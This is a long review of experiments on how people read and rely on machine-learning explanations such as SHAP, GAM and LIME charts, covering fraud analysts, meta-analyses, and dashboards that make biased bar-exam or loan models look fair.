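| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours came in bins of 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 |
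| Outdated data | A question asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 |
| Too few cases to debug | A question asked for improvements based on 20 misclassified people | 8 |

The researchers report that each person found 2.5 of the six problems on average, though the table adds up to slightly more. They marked generously, counting any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing. Most people recognised the last two problems, which the questions raised fairly directly, but people found the four faults in the data itself 11 times out of a possible 44.

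Everyone whose age had been filled in as 38 was a high earner, so the models learned that being 38 predicts a high income, and the charts accurately showed a spike there. One participant saw the spike and decided that it made sense without knowing the reason for it. Another compared average incomes in the data and concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" This check could not reveal the fault, because the averages and the chart were both based on the same faulty data. On average, participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

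Two of the eleven had the opposite reaction and made little use of the tools. One of them stopped trusting SHAP after failing to work out how it calculated its scores.

### Scrambled charts

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. Each person saw charts for either the GAM or SHAP. For about half of them, the researchers had rearranged the input names on the global and local charts, so that the least important inputs appeared most important and vice versa.

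People who saw scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no less confident in the explanations and no more likely to voice suspicions about the data, the model or the tool. They considered the model just as ready to deploy. Across the whole survey, about two thirds rated its readiness above neutral. Many relied on intuition or made up a story to fit the chart. One person who saw scrambled SHAP charts explained why it made "actual sense" that a white, college-educated, married person would earn a lot.

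Some results favour the tools. At least one of the eleven data scientists found each problem. Confidence dropped when the charts were scrambled, which means that people were responding to the content and not merely to the presence of a chart. People who were surer that they understood the charts read them more accurately. Those with more machine-learning experience also read them more accurately, and were more reluctant to deploy the model. Experience did not guarantee a good reading, though. One person with four years of it saw no red flags in scrambled charts, while another with two months was worried by the spike in age.

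GAM users read their charts more accurately, more confidently and with less mental effort than SHAP users. They were also more sceptical of the model when the charts were scrambled. These results favour glassbox models, but the GAM and SHAP charts described different models, and three of the researchers (Nori, Jenkins and Caruana) had helped to create InterpretML. The study also had no comparison group working without a tool, so it can't show whether the charts made people better or worse at finding faults.

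### Units and scales

Only 5.6% of the people in the survey could accurately describe the score axis on a local chart, and only 1.9% could do so on a global one. About half did not understand these axes at all, and often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the true answers in the data. The tutorials explained the scores, but the charts labelled the axis only "Score" or "Shap value".

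For a yes-or-no prediction like this one, SHAP scores are usually in log-odds, so readers can't treat them as percentages. A score of +1 raises a probability from 50% to 73%, but from 95% only to 98%. One of the eleven data scientists admitted not fully understanding the scores and assumed that the tool was "showing SHAP values for a reason".

The charts also used different axis ranges, so bars of the same length could stand for different amounts. One participant called this a "cardinal sin of visualization" and, when shown a force plot, asked whether users were supposed to have calipers. Many of the others did not notice and misjudged how much each input had contributed. Designers could easily fix both problems by using the same scale across charts and labelling the axis with its unit. Charts of probabilities would be even easier to read, but converting log-odds scores into percentage points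 makes each input's share depend on the others.

### Settling for a plausible answer

Four years later, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added a control group in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They gave 119 machine-learning practitioners the same census data, with the age and education faults, and asked them five multiple-choice questions about the data and model. The control group had an ordinary coding notebook without ready-made explanations. The other groups had GAM charts, SHAP charts or one of two interactive tools that let users filter the data or edit a person's details and see the new prediction.

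| Setup | Average time (minutes) | Correct answers | Mental effort (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation tool | 19.7 | 59% | 4.2 |
| GAM charts | 3.9 | 44% | 3.3 |
| SHAP charts | 4.6 | 42% | 3.5 |
| Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard | 3.3 | 41% | 4.5 |
| Google's What-If Tool | 4.6 | 42% | 4.7 |

The researchers attribute this to bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an option that seems good enough. A chart supplies a plausible answer at once, so people stop looking. The control group had to read documentation and write code, which kept them thinking. The researchers had hoped interactive tools would have the same effect, but people found them burdensome. One complained of "a ton of colors + words + toggles".

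To test this idea, the researchers wrote wrong answers that would look right at a glance or fit common beliefs about income. They report that when people with charts went wrong, they mostly chose the visually obvious option. But random clicking could also explain the results. Two of the five options counted as correct, so random clicking would score 40%, and every group with a tool scored between 41% and 44%. The researchers classed three of the five as "plausible", so random clicking would produce 60% plausible answers, and these groups gave between 55% and 65%. Participants received a flat $25, which gave them little reason to take longer. Some may have settled for a plausible answer, while others may hardly have tried.

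The gap of 15 to 18 percentage points between the control group and the others is still hard to dismiss, because the control group received the same payment and had more work to do. It also had links and hints to useful code, so the result doesn't mean that practitioners do better with no help. Prior experience did not stop people from settling on an answer early, although it made them slightly less likely to choose the visually obvious wrong one.

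In this experiment, people who were less confident in their answers tended to be more accurate, whereas in the 2020 survey confidence and accuracy rose together. In the survey, people read facts off a chart, such as which input ranked third, and could judge fairly well whether they had read them correctly. The questions in the later experiment were about the data and the model, and being able to read the chart may have made people wrongly think they knew the answers.

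### Reading a score as advice

People often take SHAP scores to show how a prediction would change if an input changed, which the scores alone can't show. When Collaris and colleagues asked what would happen to a predicted house price if a given input increased, 91% of participants answered that the price would rise or fall. In Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi's *Explanation Navigator* (2026), four of nine interviewees made the same mistake with a SHAP chart of a credit decision. One reasoned that three inputs had contributed negatively, so their values must be too low and the applicant should increase them.

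An input can have a positive SHAP score even when raising it would lower the prediction. Let f(x) = x(1 − x), with x spread evenly between 0 and 1. At x = 0.6 the prediction is 0.24 and the average is about 0.17, so SHAP gives x a score of about 0.07. But raising x to 0.7 lowers the prediction to 0.21. Similarly, a bank's model might count having three credit cards in an applicant's favour compared with the average, even though opening a fourth could hurt. LIME's scores are a better guide to the effect of changing an input, because they estimate the model's slope near the applicant's values, but only for small changes.

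Collaris and colleagues suspect that some participants used common sense instead of the chart, for example by assuming that more crime means cheaper houses. These participants would be making the same error in a different way, by answering a question about the model with a belief about the housing market.

People can be most confident when they make this kind of mistake. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 crowd workers several kinds of explanation, including bar charts of how important each input was to a medical model overall. The bars did not show SHAP scores, and the charts were certain to be accurate because the models were glassboxes. For each explanation, people judged one statement that it could settle and one that it couldn't. For example, the bar charts couldn't settle whether a higher body mass index raised the predicted risk,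 because they didn't show the direction of each input's effect.

With the bar charts, 68% of participants judged the first kind of statement correctly. Far fewer recognised that they couldn't judge the second kind from the chart, and those who did were less confident than those who wrongly thought they could. Most participants knew little or nothing about machine learning, but the result resembles that of the eleven data scientists.

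Better chart-reading skills would probably not solve this. In *Model Literacy* (Xia, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 44 university students answered questions about scatterplots produced by PCA and t-SNE, two methods that compress many variables into two dimensions. They answered 97% of the basic chart-reading questions correctly, but only about 57% of those that required understanding what the method had done to the data. Students who knew more about a method did better on its plots (correlation 0.65 for PCA and 0.45 for t-SNE). The study did not include SHAP, and the students took the knowledge tests first, which may have primed them. But using a SHAP chart also involves both reading the chart and understanding the method, so the results suggest that teaching people what a Shapley value is would help more than teaching them to read bars.

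### Correcting the reader in conversation

Adding more charts doesn't reliably help either. In the credit study, Xuan and colleagues gave the nine interviewees a dashboard with three kinds of explanation, which together could answer every question. People tended to use a favourite chart for everything, and they took the others as confirmation or ignored them. A chatbot that responded to each question with a suitable chart did not fix this, because it never told people why their reading of the first chart was wrong.

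The researchers therefore built a chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, that addresses the misunderstanding first. A language model compares the user's question with a stored description of what the current chart can and can't show. If the chart can't answer the question, the chatbot explains why and then presents another explanation that can. Ordinary code computes the scores and draws the charts, which keeps the language model from inventing them.

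In an online experiment, 316 crowd workers studied either SHAP charts or ICE curves. One group saw the chart with a short note on what it showed. A second group could also talk to a limited chatbot that explained what the chart couldn't show but offered no alternative. A third used the full system. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot. For six, the chart didn't contain the answer, and the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

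With SHAP charts, people answered "cannot tell" to 28.7% of the unanswerable questions when they had only the chart and note, 49.7% after using the limited chatbot and 65.7% after using the full system. For ICE curves, the figures were 16.4%, 34.3% and 60.6%. Accuracy on the answerable SHAP questions also rose, from 67.6% with the chart and note to 80.4% with the full system, so people had not simply learned to say "cannot tell" to everything.

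Even with the full system, people read too much into the SHAP chart about a third of the time, minutes after a chatbot had corrected them. The experiment also doesn't show that the correction has to be a conversation. The chatbot groups spent six or seven minutes asking questions, but no group spent the same time studying a printed list of the chart's limits. Such a list would be much easier to add to the SHAP package than a chatbot. But Kaur and colleagues' survey participants had a tutorial and still could not explain the axes, so a printed warning might go unread. A chatbot can at least respond when someone asks a question that the chart cannot answer, as was the case for 77.5% of the questions people typed.

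## Fraud analysts given explanations at work

Unlike the people in the SHAP experiments, who answered questions about a model, fraud analysts decide whether an online order should go through, and the model's score is one piece of evidence among many. Two studies gave the same three professional analysts explanations while they did this job on real orders. In the first, the analysts were less accurate when they saw the model's score, and explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy. The second was closer to the analysts' normal work and found no evidence that explanations helped.

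### The first study

Both studies used a large online retailer's model, which scores every order's fraud risk from 0 to 1,000. Software approves orders that score below 500 (about 82% of them) and declines those above 617 (about 3%). Analysts review the orders in between, along with a few that other rules pick out. They can see the addresses, the items, the buyer's device and the card's history. The model is least certain about these orders, so its score is least useful here.

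Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, had the analysts judge 200 orders from the data alone, then 200 with the model's score as well, then 900 with the score and an explanation. The explanations came in equal numbers from SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, which also gives each input a score but works only on models made of decision trees. All three used the same format on screen, listing the six inputs with the largest scores, in red if they made the order look more suspicious and in green if less.

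The analysts judged 62% of orders correctly from the data alone, 51% with the score and between 57% and 60% with an explanation. Their average time fell from 60 seconds to 45 with the score, and was between 43 and 50 with explanations. With explanations, the analysts appeared to regain much of the accuracy they had lost with the score, while keeping most of the gain in speed. But they were still most accurate with the data alone, and the difference between explanations and the score alone was not statistically significant.

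The three methods also gave different explanations for the same score. SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their listed inputs, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 24%. LIME used 34 of the model's 111 inputs, and one of them appeared in 90% of its explanations. An analyst who saw only one method's list could not know that another method would have listed different inputs.

### A closer copy of the job

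Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the study with the same analysts and new orders. They removed three simplifications:

- Half the orders in the first study were fraudulent. The new study used the real rate among reviewed orders, about 15%.
- Analysts could previously only approve or decline. Now they could also escalate an order to a senior colleague, as they do at work.
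- The first study counted all mistakes equally. The new one weighted them by what they would cost the retailer.

The study had seven conditions with 500 orders each. Two were placebos, in which the "explanation" listed either random inputs or irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp.

The cost measure is the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose. If v is the value of an order, then:

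revenue lost = [ Σ (β + δλ)·v over blocked genuine orders + Σ α·v over approved frauds ] / Σ (1 + λ)·v over all genuine orders

The researchers chose the constants from sales records and conversations with the analysts. A customer's future orders are worth three times the current one (λ = 3). A blocked customer has a 50% chance of abandoning the purchase (β = 0.5) and a 10% chance of never coming back (δ = 0.1). A missed fraud costs three times the order's value (α = 3; the paper prints −3, but the formula needs a positive number). For a $100 order, approving a genuine customer is worth $400, blocking one loses $80, and approving a fraud loses $300. An escalated order counts as correct but adds ten minutes to the decision time.

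| What analysts saw | Accuracy, first study | Accuracy, second study | Frauds caught, second study | Revenue lost, second study | Seconds per order, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
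| With LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With random inputs | – | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant facts | – | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

The score made analysts 28 seconds faster, mostly because they escalated 2.2% of orders instead of 5.9%. It also raised their accuracy but barely changed the revenue lost. Analysts blocked fewer genuine customers but caught almost no more fraud, and a missed fraud costs nearly four times as much as a blocked customer.

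Adding explanations to the score did not significantly improve revenue, accuracy or escalations. SHAP slowed the analysts by 16 seconds per order and TreeInterpreter by 14. The placebo lists gave similar results to the real ones.

Explanations made the analysts more confident. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. LIME produced the most confidence and the highest loss of revenue, although the difference in revenue may be due to chance. Unlike the people who saw scrambled charts in Kaur and colleagues' survey, the analysts noticed the placebos. They were less confident when using the placebos and rated the information as worse, but their decisions were about as good.

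### Why the studies reached different conclusions

Accuracy is a poor measure when fraud is rare. Someone who approved every order in the second study would be right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. But if fraudulent and genuine orders have the same average value, approving everything would lose about 13% of revenue, a worse result than any condition in the table.

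The proportion of fraud in the sample can also change which condition looks best. If only 15% of the orders in the first study had been fraudulent and the analysts had made errors at the same rates, their accuracy would have been about 77% with the data alone and between 78% and 80% with explanations, reversing the original ranking. The analysts might have behaved differently, though. People who expect fraud to be rare tend to approve most orders, and this habit leads to many more mistakes when half the sample is fraudulent.

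Neither point explains why the score lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points in the first study and raised it by almost 6 in the second. The drop in the first study came from comparing two sets of 200 orders, and it was significant only by a lenient standard (p = 0.08, with a threshold of 0.10). If the 51% was partly bad luck, accuracy would probably have risen in the next stage whatever the analysts saw.

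The contrast between the studies is also smaller than the later one suggests. In the 2024 version, Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the earlier gain from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not. Neither study found that analysts were significantly more accurate with explanations than with the model's score alone. The later study mainly shows that the apparent benefit disappears under more realistic conditions and that explanations can slow analysts down.

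### What three analysts can and cannot establish

The study had only three participants, who were all the analysts available for this work. The researchers randomly assigned orders, rather than analysts, to the conditions. This gives reasonable evidence about how these three analysts performed, and the results on speed remained after adjusting for differences between them. It is weak evidence about other analysts, or about whether a beginner would benefit more than an expert.

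The study is also limited by its small number of frauds, only about 75 among the 500 orders in each condition. Analysts caught roughly 37 of them with the score alone and 29 or 30 with the real explanations. The study is too small to tell whether that difference reflects a serious harm or chance, and it can't rule out a modest benefit. The evidence that explanations slowed the analysts is stronger than the evidence on whether they changed the quality of decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues tried a range of values for each constant and never found a significant difference in revenue, so that result doesn't depend on the exact costs.

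The analysts saw the conditions in a fixed order, with SHAP as the first explanation and the placebos last. By the end, they may have learned to skip the lists. In interviews, one analyst described ignoring explanations that made no sense and working faster as a result, while another read and double-checked them. The researchers suspect that some of this checking would not happen on a normal working day. The analysts also pointed out that they regularly hear at work which orders they got wrong, but got no such feedback in the experiment.

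### Evidence from many experiments

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, can partly make up for small samples. They usually report an effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

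In one study, people working alone were right 55% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference, but this is a weak test because it compares experiments that also differ in many other ways. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, made a more direct comparison between people who saw an AI's prediction with an explanation and people in the same experiment who saw only the prediction. Across about 7,700 participants, the benefit of explanations was tiny (g = 0.09, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). An effect of that size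 would put the average person with an explanation ahead of about 54% of the people without one.

Even this estimate may be too high. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, such as those with flawed random assignment, but only 0.05 in those with a low risk. When Haag removed the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The type of explanation made no clear difference. People given both predictions and explanations did much better than people with no AI (g = 0.52), but mostly because of the predictions. A study that compares an explained AI only with no AI can therefore make explanations look far more useful than they are.

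Haag covers only tasks with right and wrong answers and excludes experiments, such as the fraud studies, in which the same people worked under several conditions. The estimate is therefore independent of the fraud studies, and it agrees with them on the direction of the effect.

More recent experiments with explanations in ordinary prose have not found a larger benefit. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), text from a language model led people to follow the AI more often but did not make them more accurate, and some decisions took much longer. People who saw only the prediction were already fairly good at following it more often when it was right. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people after they saw a prediction and again after they saw its explanation. Accuracy stayed at 33.7% when the prediction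 was wrong and fell from 64.8% to 62.0% when it was right.

The most hopeful pooled result concerns the feedback that the fraud analysts lacked. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed Vaccaro and colleagues' data, again comparing people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. When people saw explanations, the combination did worse if they never learned the right answers (g = −0.31) and somewhat better if they did (g = 0.30), though the margin of error for the second result includes zero. Only 10 of the 74 papers had given people such feedback, and none had tested its effect by giving it to some participants and withholding it from others. The idea that feedback helps is plausible, because people can't learn when an explanation signals a mistake without finding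 out which answers were wrong, but it still needs to be tested in an experiment.

### When checking is cheaper than deciding

The strongest reply to these disappointing results is that most explanations don't make the AI's answer any easier to check, as Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In their account, over-reliance is a choice about effort, not a fixed human bias. A person can do the task, check the AI's answer or accept it, and weighs the effort of each option against the reward for being right. An explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking take little effort compared with doing the task.

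They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Mazes suit the theory well because checking a suggested route for walls is much quicker than solving a large maze, but saves little effort on a small one. The experiments varied the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the payment for a correct answer, and all three affected over-reliance. When the maze was hard and the explanation easy to check, people with explanations were less likely to accept a wrong answer. The last experiment estimated how much people valued different explanations, and the results also fitted the theory.

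This account fits the fraud studies. An analyst shown a list of six inputs has six more things to look up, and confirming them all still doesn't show whether the buyer is a thief. The analysts asked for explanations they could easily check against the rest of the data, and for a screen that showed the important details in one place.

However, the theory is limited because few real decisions come with an explanation that can prove them right, as a route through a maze does. Easy checks also help only if people make them and act on the result, which people in Buçinca and colleagues' food experiment often failed to do.

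An explanation must also contain something the reader doesn't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot deceptive text, and all three kinds of explanation improved their decisions. In the other, they judged whether a text was positive or negative, and explanations barely helped because they added little to what people could already see. The explanations may have added little for the fraud analysts too. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the model relied on the same signals as the analysts, which would also explain why its score made them faster without saving the retailer much money.

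### Highlighted text in peer review

Highlighting words in a document can backfire if it marks the wrong ones, though it seems a good way to make checking easier. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an experiment based on peer review, in which conference organisers match each submitted paper to a suitable reviewer. A model shortlists candidates, and a person chooses among them, usually in a hurry. The experiment simplified this task by having stand-in participants match a short summary to the right article.

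Some participants saw only the model's scores, while others also saw highlights from SHAP or another general-purpose method. Most people who saw the highlights considered them helpful, and they were more confident, but they chose the right match significantly less often than people who saw only the scores. One example suggests why. Rising river levels distinguished the correct article from the others, but the general-purpose methods didn't highlight this detail clearly, so a reader who trusted the highlights would have skipped the most important sentence.

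The researchers also designed highlights for this task, marking sentences and phrases that were similar in the two documents. People who saw these did better than those with only the scores and those with the general-purpose highlights. The task-specific highlights show readers where to look in the documents, which is close to what the fraud analysts had asked for, but they don't explain the model.

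## Dashboards that make a discriminatory model look fair

The fraud analysts knew their work well enough to notice when an explanation listed irrelevant facts. People without that experience may take those facts as a sign of a well-made model. In July 2026, three researchers published a crowdsourced experiment on this, using a discriminatory model. It predicts that every Black man will fail the bar exam, which qualifies people to practise law, and that everyone else will pass.

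Predicting a pass for everyone would be right 94.8% of the time, so the model's 93.7% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. The model differs from that rule only in predicting that Black men will fail. Because this lowers the accuracy, more Black men must have passed than failed, so the model is wrong about most of the people it fails.

### True details that mislead

The researchers made three dashboards for this model, with true but irrelevant details, and tested them on groups of 28, 27 and 28 people. They found that such details can produce unjustified trust in the model and other favourable beliefs about it. They measured agreement with the model, over-reliance, trust, perceived fairness and whether people noticed the bias, and not all of these differed significantly between the groups. The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence of no effect, because an experiment with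 28 people in each of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least three quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for a change of display.

Wall, Matzen and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs*, call this kind of material trust junk, by analogy with "chart junk", the decoration that clutters a graph. Trust junk makes people trust a model more but has no meaningful connection to how the model works. It can be used for fairwashing, which means making an unfair model look fair. An auditor would find no false statements on the bar-exam dashboards, whereas other forms of fairwashing falsify something, as when a modeller manipulates a partial dependence plot to hide the effect of race.

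The experiment tested four techniques. The first is excess detail, which can hide a rule that would fit in one sentence. Wall and colleagues warn that overloaded readers ignore most of what they see and rely on one simple cue, such as the model's stated confidence. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) found that written explanations of energy forecasts raised confidence but not accuracy among language models standing in for human readers, and that placebo text had a similar effect. This is only weak evidence that the mere presence of text can affect people.

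The second technique is to appeal to authority. Wall and colleagues give the examples of adding the logos of respected organisations to a chart, or citing deep-learning papers that use an approach similar to the designer's. Readers can't judge from either whether the model is any good.

The third way a dashboard can mislead is by reporting metrics selectively. A dashboard that reports 93.7% accuracy but omits the comparison figure of 94.8% makes a useless model look excellent. Breaking down the errors by race and sex would expose the problem immediately.

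The last technique is to include details that suggest a false explanation of how the model works. For example, a dashboard might truthfully show that students with better grades pass more often. A reader could easily conclude that the model uses grades, although it uses only race and sex. People are good at inventing such explanations, as the survey with scrambled SHAP charts showed.

### Better understanding, lower trust

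A larger study seems to contradict this. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) found that the better people understood a biased model, the less they trusted it. They trained a black-box model on US census data to recommend loans based on age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and sex. In a test, it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

The 818 participants, mostly non-experts, each worked through seven scenarios. Three concerned men, three concerned women, and one compared a man and a woman who differed only in sex but received opposite recommendations. After each scenario, they answered questions about what the model had done, whether they trusted it and whether it was fair.

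In the first part of the study, 438 people each saw one of six displays from five tools. Three of the displays were a LIME chart and two SHAP charts. The fourth came from ELI5, which lists the inputs' scores in a coloured table. The fifth showed ceteris-paribus profiles, which are ICE curves for a single applicant. The sixth came from Anchors, which gives an if-then rule whose conditions nearly always lead to the same prediction.

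| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The first four displays show how much each input mattered, while readers of the last two have to work it out. People who saw the last two understood the model least, perceived the least bias and trusted it most. But comprehension isn't the only influence on trust. The two SHAP charts contain the same scores and people understood them about equally well, but average trust was six points lower with the force plot.

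Across individuals, the correlation between comprehension and trust was −0.28, so differences in comprehension account for only about 8% of the variation in trust. Kaufman and colleagues then estimated how much of this link ran through perceived bias. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust:

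0.27 × (−2.35) ≈ −0.63

With perceived bias accounted for, the remaining link between comprehension and trust was close to zero (0.05). In other words, people distrusted a model because they saw that it was biased, not simply because they understood it.

A calculation like this can't prove causation, so the researchers ran three more experiments, each changing either the display or the model. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, which are roughly comparable to Hedges' g.

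| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add explicit scores to ceteris-paribus profiles | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replace the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Keep the biased model but use a more complex display | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

### Why the two findings are compatible

The last row of the table largely resolves the apparent conflict. Both groups in that experiment saw accurate displays of the same biased model. One display let people open a ceteris-paribus profile for each input, while the other had no axes and was as simple as possible. People with the extra charts perceived less bias and trusted the model more, although both groups understood it almost equally well. The pattern matches that in the bar-exam experiment, with groups more than twice as large. But the displays differed in more than one way, so the result doesn't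 show whether the added charts or the missing axes mattered more.

Both studies fit a simple account in which people trust a model less when they notice that it discriminates. Explicit scores help them notice, while unnecessary detail makes discrimination harder to see. A person can know that sex influenced a prediction, and so do well on the comprehension questions, without concluding that the model is unfair.

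Kaufman and colleagues' participants also had more help noticing bias than most users would. After each scenario, they answered a question about whether the model included "potentially discriminating factors", and one scenario compared two people who differed only in sex. Perceived bias was also an imperfect measure of real bias. Some people considered even the fairer model discriminatory because it listed sex or age as an input, and all 19 non-binary participants judged whichever model they saw to be discriminatory.

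### Noticing bias without correcting it

Kaufman and colleagues asked people what they thought of the model but did not measure whether they would follow its advice. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) measured both. In the study, 350 crowd workers predicted which loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model that was biased against women. Some workers saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's university instead, and the model penalised applicants from women's colleges.

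Among the first ten applicants, the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay. Goyal and colleagues measured fairness by dividing the women's rate by the men's:

parity = (2/5) / (3/5) ≈ 0.67

A value of 1 means equal treatment, and US anti-discrimination guidance treats anything below 0.8 as evidence of a harmful disparity.

When gender was visible, people who saw a chart of the inputs' scores were more likely to call the model unfair than people who saw only its predictions. But they also predicted that fewer women would repay, so their own decisions were less fair. When the model used universities, the chart did not help people notice the bias and again made their decisions less fair. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people rationalise a biased prediction instead of challenging it.

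The charts also raised accuracy, so a study that measured only accuracy would have made them look more useful than they were. Goyal and colleagues had built the data to imitate biased historical records, with women repaying less often than men, so copying the model's bias counted as being accurate.

Telling people about the bias worked better. After the first ten applicants, the researchers disclosed that the model failed the 0.8 test, and they told some participants which universities had mostly female students. In the university version, people who had both the charts and these disclosures recognised the unfairness more often and predicted that more women would repay. Without the charts, the full disclosure changed people's opinion of the model but did not make their decisions significantly fairer. This suggests that a loan dashboard should state the approval rates for men and women rather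 than leave readers to infer them from the scores of individual applicants.

Distrust doesn't guarantee better decisions either. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) studied people who used an AI's recommendations to guess occupations from short biographies. People were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the AI when its explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted words relevant to the job. But according to *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's university news article about the research, these decisions were no more accurate.

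### Trust as a measure of success

A rise in trust is therefore good only if the model deserves it. In their experiments, Kaufman and colleagues increased trust by making the model fairer, but also by making its bias harder to see. Someone with only the trust ratings could not tell which had happened.

Trust ratings also depend on factors that have little to do with the display. Participants in the same study trusted the model 1.26 standard deviations more when they expected it to give them a loan, or when they agreed that it would be right to refuse them. This was nearly three times the effect of replacing the biased model with a fairer one.

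Trust ratings also do not reliably predict what people will do. In *Show me the evidence*, a 2026 study of AI-supported fact-checking, trust explained only 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI's advice. *Missing Pieces* (2024) tested four designs of a tool that estimated earnings for gig drivers. The two least trusted designs, rated 3.08 and 2.77, had reliance scores of 0.59 or slightly above. The basic design was rated higher for trust, at 3.16, but had a reliance score of only 0.32. Perhaps the drivers found the estimates useful despite their doubts.

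People can even trust the less useful display more. Wall and colleagues describe an experiment with forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, in which people most trusted simple charts with a single line or one shaded range, but predicted the trend worst when using them. Trust and performance both improved as the charts included more forecasts, up to between six and nine. So extra detail isn't always trust junk. These forecasts helped because they were relevant to the question people had to answer.

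In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) recommend measuring whether people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Their review found 22 studies that did this with objective measures. Seven reported that an intervention such as an explanation improved appropriate reliance, five reported a decline, and six reported no clear effect. Most of the studies tested novices.

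In the bar-exam case, even this measure would need a breakdown by group. Someone who agreed with all the model's predictions would be right 93.7% of the time, so neither their overall accuracy nor their rate of agreement would look alarming. The harm would show up only in their decisions about Black men.

### Three experts and a promise

People's opinions of a display can be as unreliable as their trust in a model. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, October 2026) presents a tool intended to prevent over-trust by showing where explanation methods disagree. It puts SHAP and LIME scores side by side for a model made of many decision trees. Each row is an input, and each cell is a range of that input's values. The cell's colour shows the average score, and a square inside it shows how many of the trees' rules use that range.

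The idea is plausible. In a test on German credit records, the SHAP and LIME scores agreed about applicants with other instalment plans, but the trees' rules gave the opposite result. However, the squares could mislead readers in a new way, because an input can appear in many rules and still barely change the predictions.

Three experts tried the tool, two in visualisation and one in meteorological data. They used it to study a model that predicts when a weather simulation and real observations will disagree about ice in clouds. All three agreed that the tool would help them avoid over-trusting a model, and strongly agreed that they would use it on other data. But only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure. The meteorological expert, the only one who regularly worked with this kind of data, found it hardest to connect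 the rules to the scores.

Kathirgamanathan and colleagues describe the evaluation as preliminary and acknowledge that they did not compare XALIGN with another display. They also did not measure whether the experts became less likely to accept wrong predictions. The experts' own forecast is a poor substitute for that measurement, because people are not good at judging how a display has affected them. In Kaufman and colleagues' study, the correlation between how well people thought they understood the model and how well they did was only 0.33. Most people in the peer-review experiment also thought the harmful highlights had helped them.

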